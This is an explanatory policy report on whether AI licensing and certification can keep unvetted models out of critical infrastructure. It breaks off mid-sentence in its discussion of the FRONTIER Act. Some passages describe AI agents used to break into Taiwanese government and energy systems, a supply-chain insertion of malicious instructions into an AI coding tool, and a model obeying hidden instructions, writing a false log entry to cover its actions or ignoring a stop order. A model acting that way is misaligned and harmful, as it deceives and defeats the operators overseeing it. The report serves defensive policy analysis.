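# Can national AI classification and certification keep unvetted models out of critical infrastructure?

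## How could an unvetted AI model end up running critical infrastructure?

Under national AI classification and certification schemes, a government decides by law which AI systems people may use, and where. Some laws already sort AI systems by what they can do or where they are used, and attach duties to the riskier groups. Some proposals go further and would require a licence or certificate before anyone could release a powerful model or connect one to a power grid, a payment network or a weapon.

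The US Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), starts from this definition. Many of these systems already use AI. Banks have relied on it to detect fraud for more than a decade, grid companies use it to predict which equipment needs maintenance, and the US military is bringing the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, into its command and control. Much of the older software makes only one kind of prediction, but general-purpose language models can write commands as well as reports, and many capable ones are free to download.

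An unvetted model is one that has not passed the review that applies, or would apply, to its intended use. It may be sound, but nobody with the authority to approve it has checked. A rogue deployment is an AI system running in or against critical infrastructure without the required approval. The term covers deployments by a careless engineer as well as by a foreign intelligence service, and it does not imply that the model has aims of its own.

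### From a file of numbers to an agent

An AI model is a trained program, stored as a file of numbers called weights, that does nothing on its own. An AI system combines the model with the software, data access and permissions it needs to do a job. The same model might draft shift reports in one system and open circuit breakers in another, so a favourable assessment of the model is only partial evidence that a system using it is safe.

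Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, distinguishes these models from open-source software, which usually comes under standard licences granting broad rights. Open-weight models often carry custom terms that limit commercial or other uses. Those terms are a private contract between developer and user, so accepting them does not amount to official approval. When a company uses a hosted model, the provider receives its requests and can look for misuse and close the account. A company that runs downloaded weights can keep everything on its own machines, and Cooley points out that it then becomes responsible for controlling access, monitoring the system and fixing security flaws.

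An agent is software that uses a model to make decisions and act on them. Building one from a downloaded model takes several parts:

- the weights, and a computer with enough memory to hold them;
- software that loads the weights and passes text in and out;
- agent software, which gives the model a goal, reads the action it proposes, carries that action out, returns the result and repeats the cycle;
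- tools, such as a command line, a database connection or an interface to a control program;
- credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or accounts that make other computers accept the agent's commands;
- a network route to the equipment.

Agent software is easy to get. Two free programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, let language models carry out multi-step tasks on their own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* (2026). Credentials and a network route are harder to get. They belong to the operator, the organisation that runs the infrastructure system and decides what to connect to it. An agent gains access if the operator's staff hand them over, a supplier's product already has them, or somebody steals or bypasses them.

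### How close to the machinery?

Operational technology consists of the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. Engineers often use the Purdue model, which describes an industrial site as a stack of levels. Sensors and valves are at level 0. Programmable logic controllers, the small computers that control them directly, are at level 1. Control-room and site-wide systems are at levels 2 and 3, and ordinary business computers are at levels 4 and 5.

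The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries used this stack to map where AI appears. Their voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), puts small predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. A downloaded language model therefore tends to start some distance from the machinery. To keep it there, the guidance recommends that operators push data outwards and avoid giving the AI system a standing connection back in. It also advises that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in these settings.

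Keeping a model away from the controls offers less protection than the diagram implies, because the model can still influence the plant through the people who read its output. ARI cites a review of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and the military, which found that human oversight weakens once an automated system has offered an answer. If control-room staff accept every recommendation, a model with read-only access has more control over the plant than its permissions suggest.

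### Three ways in

The simplest way is for an operator's own staff to introduce one. CISA gives a fictional example in which a company wants AI to detect failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead, using sensor readings and maintenance records, and to cut downtime by a quarter. The guidance lists buying a system, building one in house and customising a vendor's product as options. An engineer might build the system in house with a downloaded model. The model reads exported logs and its predictions are good. Some months later, to save a step, a colleague lets the model's account schedule shutdowns directly. Everyone has acted in good faith, and perhaps nobody outside the company would hear about it at any stage.

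A supplier can bring in an unvetted model as part of a product. According to CISA, some industrial devices now come with AI built in, for uses such as predicting changes in grid frequency, and may need an internet connection to work. A utility might buy a monitoring unit whose maker has added an open-weight model to explain alarms, then receive a different model in a routine update, without anyone at the utility having chosen either one. CISA urges operators to demand a list of each product's software components, ask where its models run, and insist on being able to switch off the AI features.

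Evidence from older equipment casts doubt on whether operators know what their suppliers have installed. In August 2026 US agencies warned of attacks on industrial controllers made by Siemens. Brian Proctor, head of a company that tests the security of industrial systems, said the warning acknowledged that most users of these controllers do not know theirs are reachable from the internet, because an outside vendor made the connection (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). His comment concerns network connections rather than AI models, but a buyer who has missed an internet connection could easily miss a model too.

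Suppliers can also lose control of their own products. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant whose affected extension had 964,000 installations. ARI reports that the code failed to run only because of a syntax error. Vetting the underlying model would have helped little, because the attacker tampered with the product around it.

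Attackers can also bring an unvetted model into an operator's systems without the operator's consent. In July 2026, hackers used a group of AI agents to attack Taiwan's government. Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company that recovered the attackers' working files, reported that up to eight agents at a time mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records in four days. The campaign then spread to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, according to Liu, in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*. Reports of the case describe scanning and theft, but not an agent operating physical equipment. Dream's researchers traced the attackers' platform to Hermes and OpenClaw but could not identify the underlying model. The case is therefore evidence that attackers use freely available agent software, but it doesn't establish whether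 the model had open weights.

Accounts differ on how much people directed the attack. The chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center believed it was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents. The security researcher Cris Thomas told Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, that "there's still a human in there somewhere", choosing the target and setting the objective. The ministry's and Thomas's accounts seem more accurate, because someone did pick Taiwan. The difference matters little for an approval scheme, because the attackers would not have applied for a certificate in either case.

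The Siemens case is even harder to fit into a rule about connecting AI. The intruders used AI to write attack scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, and the agencies judged that the intruders were probably preparing for later disruption. The controller receives an ordinary script. The model that wrote it can stay on the attacker's computer, so an inspector at the plant would find no AI system to examine.

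### What a government can ask for

Debates about AI rules use five terms loosely, though their requirements differ greatly. Classification means sorting AI systems into legal or risk categories, much as age ratings sort films. A category restricts nothing until a rule attaches limits to it. Registration means telling an authority that something exists, as parents do when they register a birth, and requires no permission. A licence is permission that someone must get before acting, such as a driving licence.

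Certification is a formal finding that a system or organisation meets a stated standard. A garage that passes a car at its annual inspection certifies that one car, in its condition that day. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. For example, a toy maker must show that a toy meets the safety rules before selling it in the European Union. The maker does the checks itself in some cases and goes to an outside body in others, then puts the CE mark on the toy.

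A government could require any of these without the others. It could register AI systems without an inspector testing any of them, and a law can class a system as high-risk but let its maker assess it.

### Three places to intervene

Any government requirement has to apply to someone at some point between a model's training and its first command to equipment such as a pump. A release check is a review before a developer publishes a model or offers it to customers. It happens early and can cover every later use at once, but published weights are hard to withdraw because people keep their copies.

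A compute check applies to the companies that supply the chips or cloud computers a model runs on. A cloud company might have to identify its customers or refuse to run certain models. The check's reach depends partly on whether the model needs rented machines.

A connection check takes place when someone gives an AI system access to infrastructure by issuing it an account, opening a network route or installing the device that contains it. The operator may carry out the check under its own policy or outside rules, such as the mandatory security standards that already apply to parts of the electricity grid. This check is the closest to the point where harm could occur, and operators have to repeat it at every site.

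Each route in meets each check differently, which gives nine questions.

| Route | Release check | Compute check | Connection check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's staff connect the model | Would a review have covered the model they downloaded, and would they know the result? | Would any chip or cloud supplier notice the model running on the operator's own machines? | Must staff get approval before the model receives an account or a route to the controls? |
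| A supplier builds the model into a product | Does the review still count after the supplier has altered the model? | Can a cloud company tell that an industrial product depends on an unvetted model? | Does approval of the product cover the model inside it, and the next update? |
| An intruder directs the model from outside | Would refusing a release in one country keep the weights from an attacker in another? | Can the owner of the computers recognise the attack and stop it? | What can an approval rule do about someone who never asks for approval? |

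### The 2024 Homeland Security framework

The United States has tried advising the companies involved on how to divide this work. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. The board stemmed from President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (DHS, 2024), and its members included the heads of technology and infrastructure companies. In November 2024 DHS published a framework, developed with the board, that set out voluntary responsibilities for cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government across 16 sectors.

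The duties for the three industrial groups roughly match the three checks. Cloud providers were to vet their hardware and software suppliers, control access and protect their data centres. According to Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*, developers were to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks. Operators were to maintain strong cybersecurity around their AI systems, be open about using them, and share results on how the systems performed. A company could decline any of its duties without penalty. The law firm Morrison Foerster contrasted the American framework with the European Union's AI Act, which places legal obligations on high-risk systems before they reach the market.

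The incoming Trump administration ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, including the board, on January 20, 2025, and DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the board from March 7. The same notice closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where companies and officials could discuss cyber risks in private. Some sectors then shared less with the federal government. The oil and gas industry stopped passing on its cyber working group's findings until legal protections returned, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. By July 2026 the department had a replacement for the council, named ANCHOR-CI.

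Federal work on AI in infrastructure has continued elsewhere, still in the form of guidance. CISA issued its principles for operational technology in December 2025. In April 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began developing a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the profile as a guide to risk management practices for operators to consider.

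## Why license AI by what it can do and where it is used?

An operator can read guidance like this, decide that following it costs too much, and connect the model anyway. Supporters of licensing object to leaving that choice to the operator, because much of the damage from a bad decision would fall on other people.

### When lawsuits come too late

Most products reach the market without a licence. If a heater catches fire, its owner can sue the maker for damages, which gives the maker a reason to build safer heaters. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that safety rules work better than lawsuits when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, when victims are unlikely to sue, or when a regulator understands the danger better than the company does.

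A small AI supplier whose product blacked out a city could not pay for the damage, and no payment could undo some of it, such as the death of a patient whose ventilator lost power. A utility that loses a large transformer may wait more than a year for a replacement. Most of the people affected would never have chosen the model or signed a contract with anyone who did.

The buyer is poorly placed to protect them. A utility can measure how much water a pump moves, but it cannot learn from a few weeks of trials how a language model responds to a rare combination of alarms. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that companies should not write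 the safety rules for their own products.

Knowledge is also the weakest point in the argument for licensing. Shavell's reasoning supports regulation when the regulator understands the danger better than the company does, but AI developers know far more about their models than any government does. A licensing body would have to close much of that gap before anyone could rely on its approval.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

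In May 2023, Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* proposed that the government define a class of high-risk systems that control infrastructure such as electricity grids and water supplies. Developers would build "safety brakes" into these systems so that people could slow them or shut them down, and operators would test the brakes regularly. The systems would run only in licensed data centres, where they could also be stopped. Microsoft also wanted licences for developers of the most capable models, so its plan regulated AI by both capability and use.

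Earlier that month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. He also called for independent audits and for tests of whether models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto other computers.

The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published their own plan that September, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It proposed an independent body to license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It also borrowed the phrase "safety brakes" but gave it a different meaning, which includes notifying people when AI is making a decision about them and giving them a right to human review. Those measures would help someone refused a loan but do little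 to protect a power grid, where the damage could be complete before anyone asked for a review.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, made the fullest argument for checking models before release. It identified three problems with the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers struggle to make a released model reliably refuse harmful requests. Models also spread quickly, through publication, theft or imitation, so a regulator who waits for evidence of harm may be too late to contain the model. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to show governments what companies were building, and a means of enforcement, such as licensing.

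### Where the idea stands in late 2026

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further than the company's earlier proposals. It calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for laws that would let governments restrict access to computing power if a capability became too dangerous. Microsoft has also made its safety brake proposal more specific. Every AI agent would have its own identity, a named owner and only the permissions its task requires. For high-consequence systems, a control outside the model could pause, isolate or terminate it. An external control matters because a model that is malfunctioning or following an attacker's instructions may not obey an order to stop.

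Members of Congress have turned the idea into bills. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal evaluation of advanced models, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A newer Senate bill would require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes starting with classification. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common scale of AI hazard levels within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards.

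The scale is modeled on two existing ones. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the effects of an accident could reach, from the immediate area to the land beyond the site. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses four biosafety levels, each with stricter laboratory precautions than the one below. Federal examiners would enforce the AI scale by working inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. They would have full access to facilities and models during development.

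The plan treats defence separately. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before deployment. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and a company that knowingly hid a serious risk could be liable for the resulting harm. Outside defence, the framework concentrates on developers. It does not specify what a power company would have to do before connecting a model at a given hazard level, or which agency could refuse a release. Since the hazard levels do not exist yet, nobody can tell how many models would face strict controls.

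### A certificate that a computer can check

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, begins at the other end, with the place where an organisation wants to use the AI. Saparning, an AI engineer, argues that existing audits and risk frameworks describe systems without answering whether a particular one may operate in a particular hospital or power grid. His proposed certificate would give that answer in a form that other software could read. The process would work as follows:

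1. The applicant describes one deployment: the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people supervising it, the shutdown controls and the intended use. The country and the sector determine which policy applies.
2. The applicant submits evidence, such as security statements, a monitoring plan and the results of attempts to make the system misbehave. Each file receives a timestamp and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
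3. Software checks that all the required evidence is there. If some is missing, it refuses the application or passes it to a human reviewer.
4. Tests produce scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment (how closely the system's behaviour matches what people intend), effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. Each score has a margin of uncertainty.
5. The software compares every score with a minimum, so excellent record-keeping cannot make up for a faulty off switch. For critical infrastructure, the bottom of each margin must also clear the minimum. A control score of 80 with a margin from 72 to 88 would fail if the minimum were 75.
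6. If the system passes, the certifying authority issues a digitally signed certificate. It states what the system may do, any conditions, the expiry date and the hash of the full assessment record.

Before connecting the system, a utility could look up the certificate, verify its signature and confirm that the authority had not revoked it. An insurer or regulator could do the same. Anyone with the assessment record could recompute its hash to see whether someone had changed it. The authority could revoke the certificate after a serious incident, or if the system changed beyond its approved scope, and would record the revocation in a public log.

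The best feature of the design is its narrow scope. Approval to summarise logs at one utility would not carry over to switching breakers at another. However, the scoring rule contains a basic error. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet requires the score to exceed a minimum, so on a literal reading, more dangerous systems would pass more easily. Reversing the scale would fix this, but the error suggests that the scheme is still some way from use, and the proposal reports no trial.

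The cryptography also proves less than Saparning claims. A hash shows that a test report has not changed since someone submitted it, but the hash would be just as valid if the applicant had invented the results. The certificate's listed contents also omit a fingerprint of the model's weights, so an operator would need a further check to notice that a supplier had swapped the model.

Saparning predicts that insurers will enforce the scheme before governments do, by refusing to cover uncertified systems. That could influence utilities, which need liability cover, and through them their suppliers, but it would not deter intruders, who don't need insurance.

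### One model, two jobs

Suppose a utility could use the same language model for either of two jobs. In the first, the model reads maintenance logs and writes a weekly summary for an engineer. In the second, it opens and closes circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect parts of the grid.

The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* offers a way to tell these jobs apart. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, wrote it with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. A regulator using it rates the severity of each possible harm by its scale, breadth and duration, and by whether it falls unusually hard on one group. The regulator rates likelihood by the harm's probability and frequency, how hard a fault is to catch in time, and how little choice people have about being exposed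 to it. The regulator can score each factor from 1 to 5.

The same model, with identical weights, can score differently for difficulty of detection depending only on its job. A misleading summary might score 2, since the engineer can check the logs, while a wrong breaker command might score 5, because the power goes off before anyone has reviewed the command.

In the same job, a more capable model reduces some risks and increases others. A weak model controlling circuit breakers may misread a label and cut power to the wrong district. A strong model would probably make that mistake less often, which makes it the better choice for routine work. But it could also do more damage if an attacker hid instructions in the text it reads. It might write code to exploit an unpatched flaw, or write a plausible log entry to hide what it had done. The weak model would fail at either task.

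| Model and job | Rule based only on capability | Rule based only on use |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model summarises logs | No review | No review |
| Weak model switches breakers | No review, although one misread label could cut power | Full review |
| Strong model summarises logs | Review before release | No review, although the model might find a route from the log server to the controls |
| Strong model switches breakers | Review of the model, but not of the equipment it can reach | Full review, but perhaps with tests designed for weaker models |

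In practice, capability rules have mostly used the amount of computation in training as a rough substitute for capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. The paper notes that these thresholds, like the leading companies' own safety policies, set requirements for developers as capability rises but barely address who may obtain that capability afterwards. They do not cover, for example, an engineer at a utility who downloads a model.

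Rules about use have the opposite weakness. The hackers who attacked Taiwan's government weren't approved for any use in the first place, and their conduct was already illegal. Regulation can hinder people like them only by affecting which models and computers they can get.

A laboratory's biosafety level depends on both the organism and what the researchers intend to do with it. Growing a large quantity of a microbe, for example, can call for more protection than testing a small sample. An AI hazard scale could likewise assign one level to a strong model that reads exported logs and a higher level to the same model with access to breakers. The November 2026 framework cites biosafety levels as a precedent, but outside defence it applies them only to the model.

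### How far does the comparison with aircraft, drugs and reactors hold?

Supporters of licensing often say AI is the only dangerous technology without a licence. Saparning lists airworthiness certificates, drug approvals and the permission a power plant needs to join the grid, and says AI has no equivalent. Those licensing systems depend on conditions that AI only partly meets.

One condition is that the approved object stays the same. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design, then certifies that each aircraft conforms to it, and a major modification needs fresh approval. A drug approval covers a particular substance and manufacturing process. Model weights are easier to identify in one respect, because a hash can confirm that two copies match exactly. But a user with modest equipment can retrain a downloaded model in an afternoon and change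 its tools or permissions in minutes. After such changes, approval of the original is little evidence of how the modified system will behave.

American drug regulation also has to deal with unapproved uses of approved products, because doctors may prescribe a drug for a condition that the regulator never reviewed. This is tolerable partly because doctors are themselves licensed and know the patient. A release check on AI would likewise need a competent person where the model is used, and at a power company that person works for the operator.

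Licensing also needs a test that people accept. The wings of an airliner must bear one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service. Drug makers run trials that compare treated patients with untreated ones. There is much less agreement on how to test AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a review of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, noted that agreed methods for evaluating a model's ability to mount cyberattacks, help make weapons or escape control did not yet exist. An agency could issue licences without such methods, but its decisions would be hard for companies to predict, and the public would have little reason to trust them.

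AI differs most from nuclear power and aviation in that copies of a model are harder to control. Inspectors can count nuclear fuel, and airliners need runways. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that training a leading AI model takes hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that only about five to ten American firms do it, so a government can find those firms. But once a firm publishes a model's weights, others can copy them, and the government can no longer control who has the model.

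In 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX with flight-control software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes killed 346 people. Certification had failed, but regulators around the world could still ground the fleet in March 2019 because every aircraft had a registered owner and needed permission to fly. Nobody could withdraw an open-weight model in the same way. But substations and pumping stations stay in one place and have known owners, so the aviation comparison works much better for permission to connect AI to them than for permission to publish it.

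### Can a government run such a scheme?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing would work in the United States. It criticizes policymakers for choosing a tool before deciding which harm it should prevent, and for giving too little thought to whether an agency could run it. Disclosure helps only if someone can verify what companies disclose. A register needs a workable definition of what belongs in it. A licensing agency needs standards that do not yet exist and staff whom AI companies can offer higher pay, and it may protect established firms from competitors. Auditors need agreed methods and independence from the companies that pay them.

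Supporters of licensing have proposed ways to address the staffing problem. The November 2026 framework would draw on the national laboratories, which already employ weapons and computing specialists, and Microsoft wants governments to build on testing methods that companies have already developed. Using those methods would save time but make the agency more dependent on the firms it regulates, which was part of the problem at the FAA. The objection that licensing chooses a regulatory tool before identifying a harm is easier to answer for infrastructure than for AI in general. A rule such as "No AI system may operate a breaker without approval" identifies both the danger and the responsible party, which a licence for "powerful AI" does not do.

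Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more fundamental objection in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). They argued that licensing could not keep capable models from determined wrongdoers, because training costs keep falling and such models are already in circulation. They also argued that it would leave the market to a few large companies, so a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone who relied on it. They preferred to strengthen the likely targets of attack. Saparning's proposal gives some support to their worry about concentration, since he counts "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents" among the advantages for whoever controls certification.

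Kapoor and Narayanan are largely right about the spread of models, and in the United States a licence to publish weights would also face free-speech challenges. Release controls may still delay that spread. Microsoft accepts that powerful capabilities will spread, and wants governments and companies to use the time after each breakthrough to repair the systems that attackers could target. The value of a release licence depends on how long the delay lasts and how much an operator can fix in that time. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is weaker against a licence to connect, because a utility can apply one to its own equipment however many copies of a model exist.

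### Models, uses or companies?

Some critics of model licences would regulate only what people do with AI. SCSP takes this view, arguing that risk depends on context and that existing regulators know their own sectors. An electricity regulator already understands what happens when a breaker opens at the wrong moment, while a new AI agency would have to learn this. Regulating only use also leaves developers free to experiment.

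Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules about use can be just as burdensome as rules about models. They fall on the many organisations that adopt AI instead of the few that develop it, and the cost of compliance may put adopters off using it. This concern is serious for a clinic or a small retailer, but less so for a power company, which already follows detailed safety rules and could cause far more harm.

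Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, partly on the grounds that computing thresholds fail. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That same year OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below this threshold but outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics. Such models also improve when they have more computing time to work on an answer, which a measure of training alone does not capture.

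Even measuring the computation used in training is hard. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the computation used to produce artificial training data, or that used in a failed run that engineers restarted. Different states could decide differently, and companies could arrange their work to stay just under the threshold.

Regulating companies avoids many of these problems. A rule might apply to any firm that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year, and cover everything the firm does, including its security against theft and its use of unreleased models. Large developers could no longer escape scrutiny by making a dangerous model small.

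Ball and Ramakrishnan designed this rule for a handful of leading developers and do not offer it as the only form of AI regulation. A two-person firm could still download an open-weight model, retrain it on substation manuals and sell it to utilities while spending far too little to come under the rule. Unless a separate rule governed connecting the product to utility systems, each utility would have to decide for itself whether the product was safe.

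## Which models would American release reviews catch?

Federal reviewers would probably never see a model that a two-person firm retrains and sells to utilities. They do see some models before release. A June 2026 executive order invites AI companies to show the government their strongest models, and three bills in Congress would make some form of review compulsory. All of these schemes start with the developer, so their effect on a power company depends on how far the developer's duties extend after a model is released.

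### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The announcement started the process that led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

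The order describes a review that companies may join or ignore. Two law firms' summaries, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, give its main steps:

1. Agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) have 60 days to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. They also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
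2. A developer asks the government whether its model crosses that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model crosses it, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

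No step in the review ends with the government refusing a model. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, asked for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

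The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that is merely unreliable could fall below the threshold. The threshold is also secret, so an American utility comparing two models can't look it up. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the threshold with the EU AI Act's public criteria for classifying systems.

The review carries its own security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

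### A voluntary review that companies may not feel free to refuse

The 60 days ended in early August. The administration reportedly finished its framework for the voluntary review that month but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot confirm reports that it leaves out open-weight models, the hardest kind to withdraw after release. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

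Adam Conner also wrote the think tank's article, which argues that the review has become a licence in practice. He cites events from June and July. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. On June 26, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

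The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects that a president can now decide such cases alone, under criteria that outsiders cannot read. An administration could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's, and the rejected company would have no published standard to cite in its defence.

The order's clause against licensing offers less protection than it seems to, because it limits only what one section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department has separate powers under export-control law. The critics are therefore right about the effect on Anthropic and OpenAI, which could not release their models widely while the government objected. The government would have much less leverage over a foreign developer with little business in the United States. Utilities also can't look up whether a model has passed review,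 because the government publishes no list of those that have.

### The SI Force and its December deadline

Trump signed a separate accord with six named companies on September 29, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord contained safety promises but no dates.

In early October the White House unveiled the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported the launch in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. The task force adopted its charter later that month, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

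On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on their first deadlines. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord nonbinding, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

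Because the accord applies to companies, an auditor could examine models that the six never sell, as well as their open-weight models. How much the auditors see will depend on the terms they agree with the companies. Other developers have no obligations under the accord, however capable their models are.

### The FRONTIER Act

None of the three main bills had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would override stronger state laws.

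The oldest proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties | Start |
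|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No delay stated for model reports; the government has 180 days to set up the incident channel |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register | One year after the bill becomes law |
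| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside tester, which reports at least every six months | One year after the government licenses the first tester able to take the work |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says about five companies would fall into FRONTIER's top tier and calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart". Most of its text supports that description. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model, or face a penalty of $10,000 a day. But the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, and the bill sets no safety test for accepting it, so the requirement amounts to registration.

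Some of that visibility could help a utility, because a developer's report would have to state the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use and the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The utility's engineers could read the report before connecting the model, although the developer could redact parts to protect trade secrets or security.

The bill calls the licensed testers independent verification organisations. They would need to show they were independent of the AI industry, and the developer would have to give them access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. They could recommend changes but not stop a release. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

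The Secretary could then issue an emergency order that could stop a developer from training a model, releasing it or using it internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a fresh finding each time. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could face ten years in prison. The developer could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court.

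This would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could not repeat June's export controls on that ground, though it might still try them on another.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. One incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

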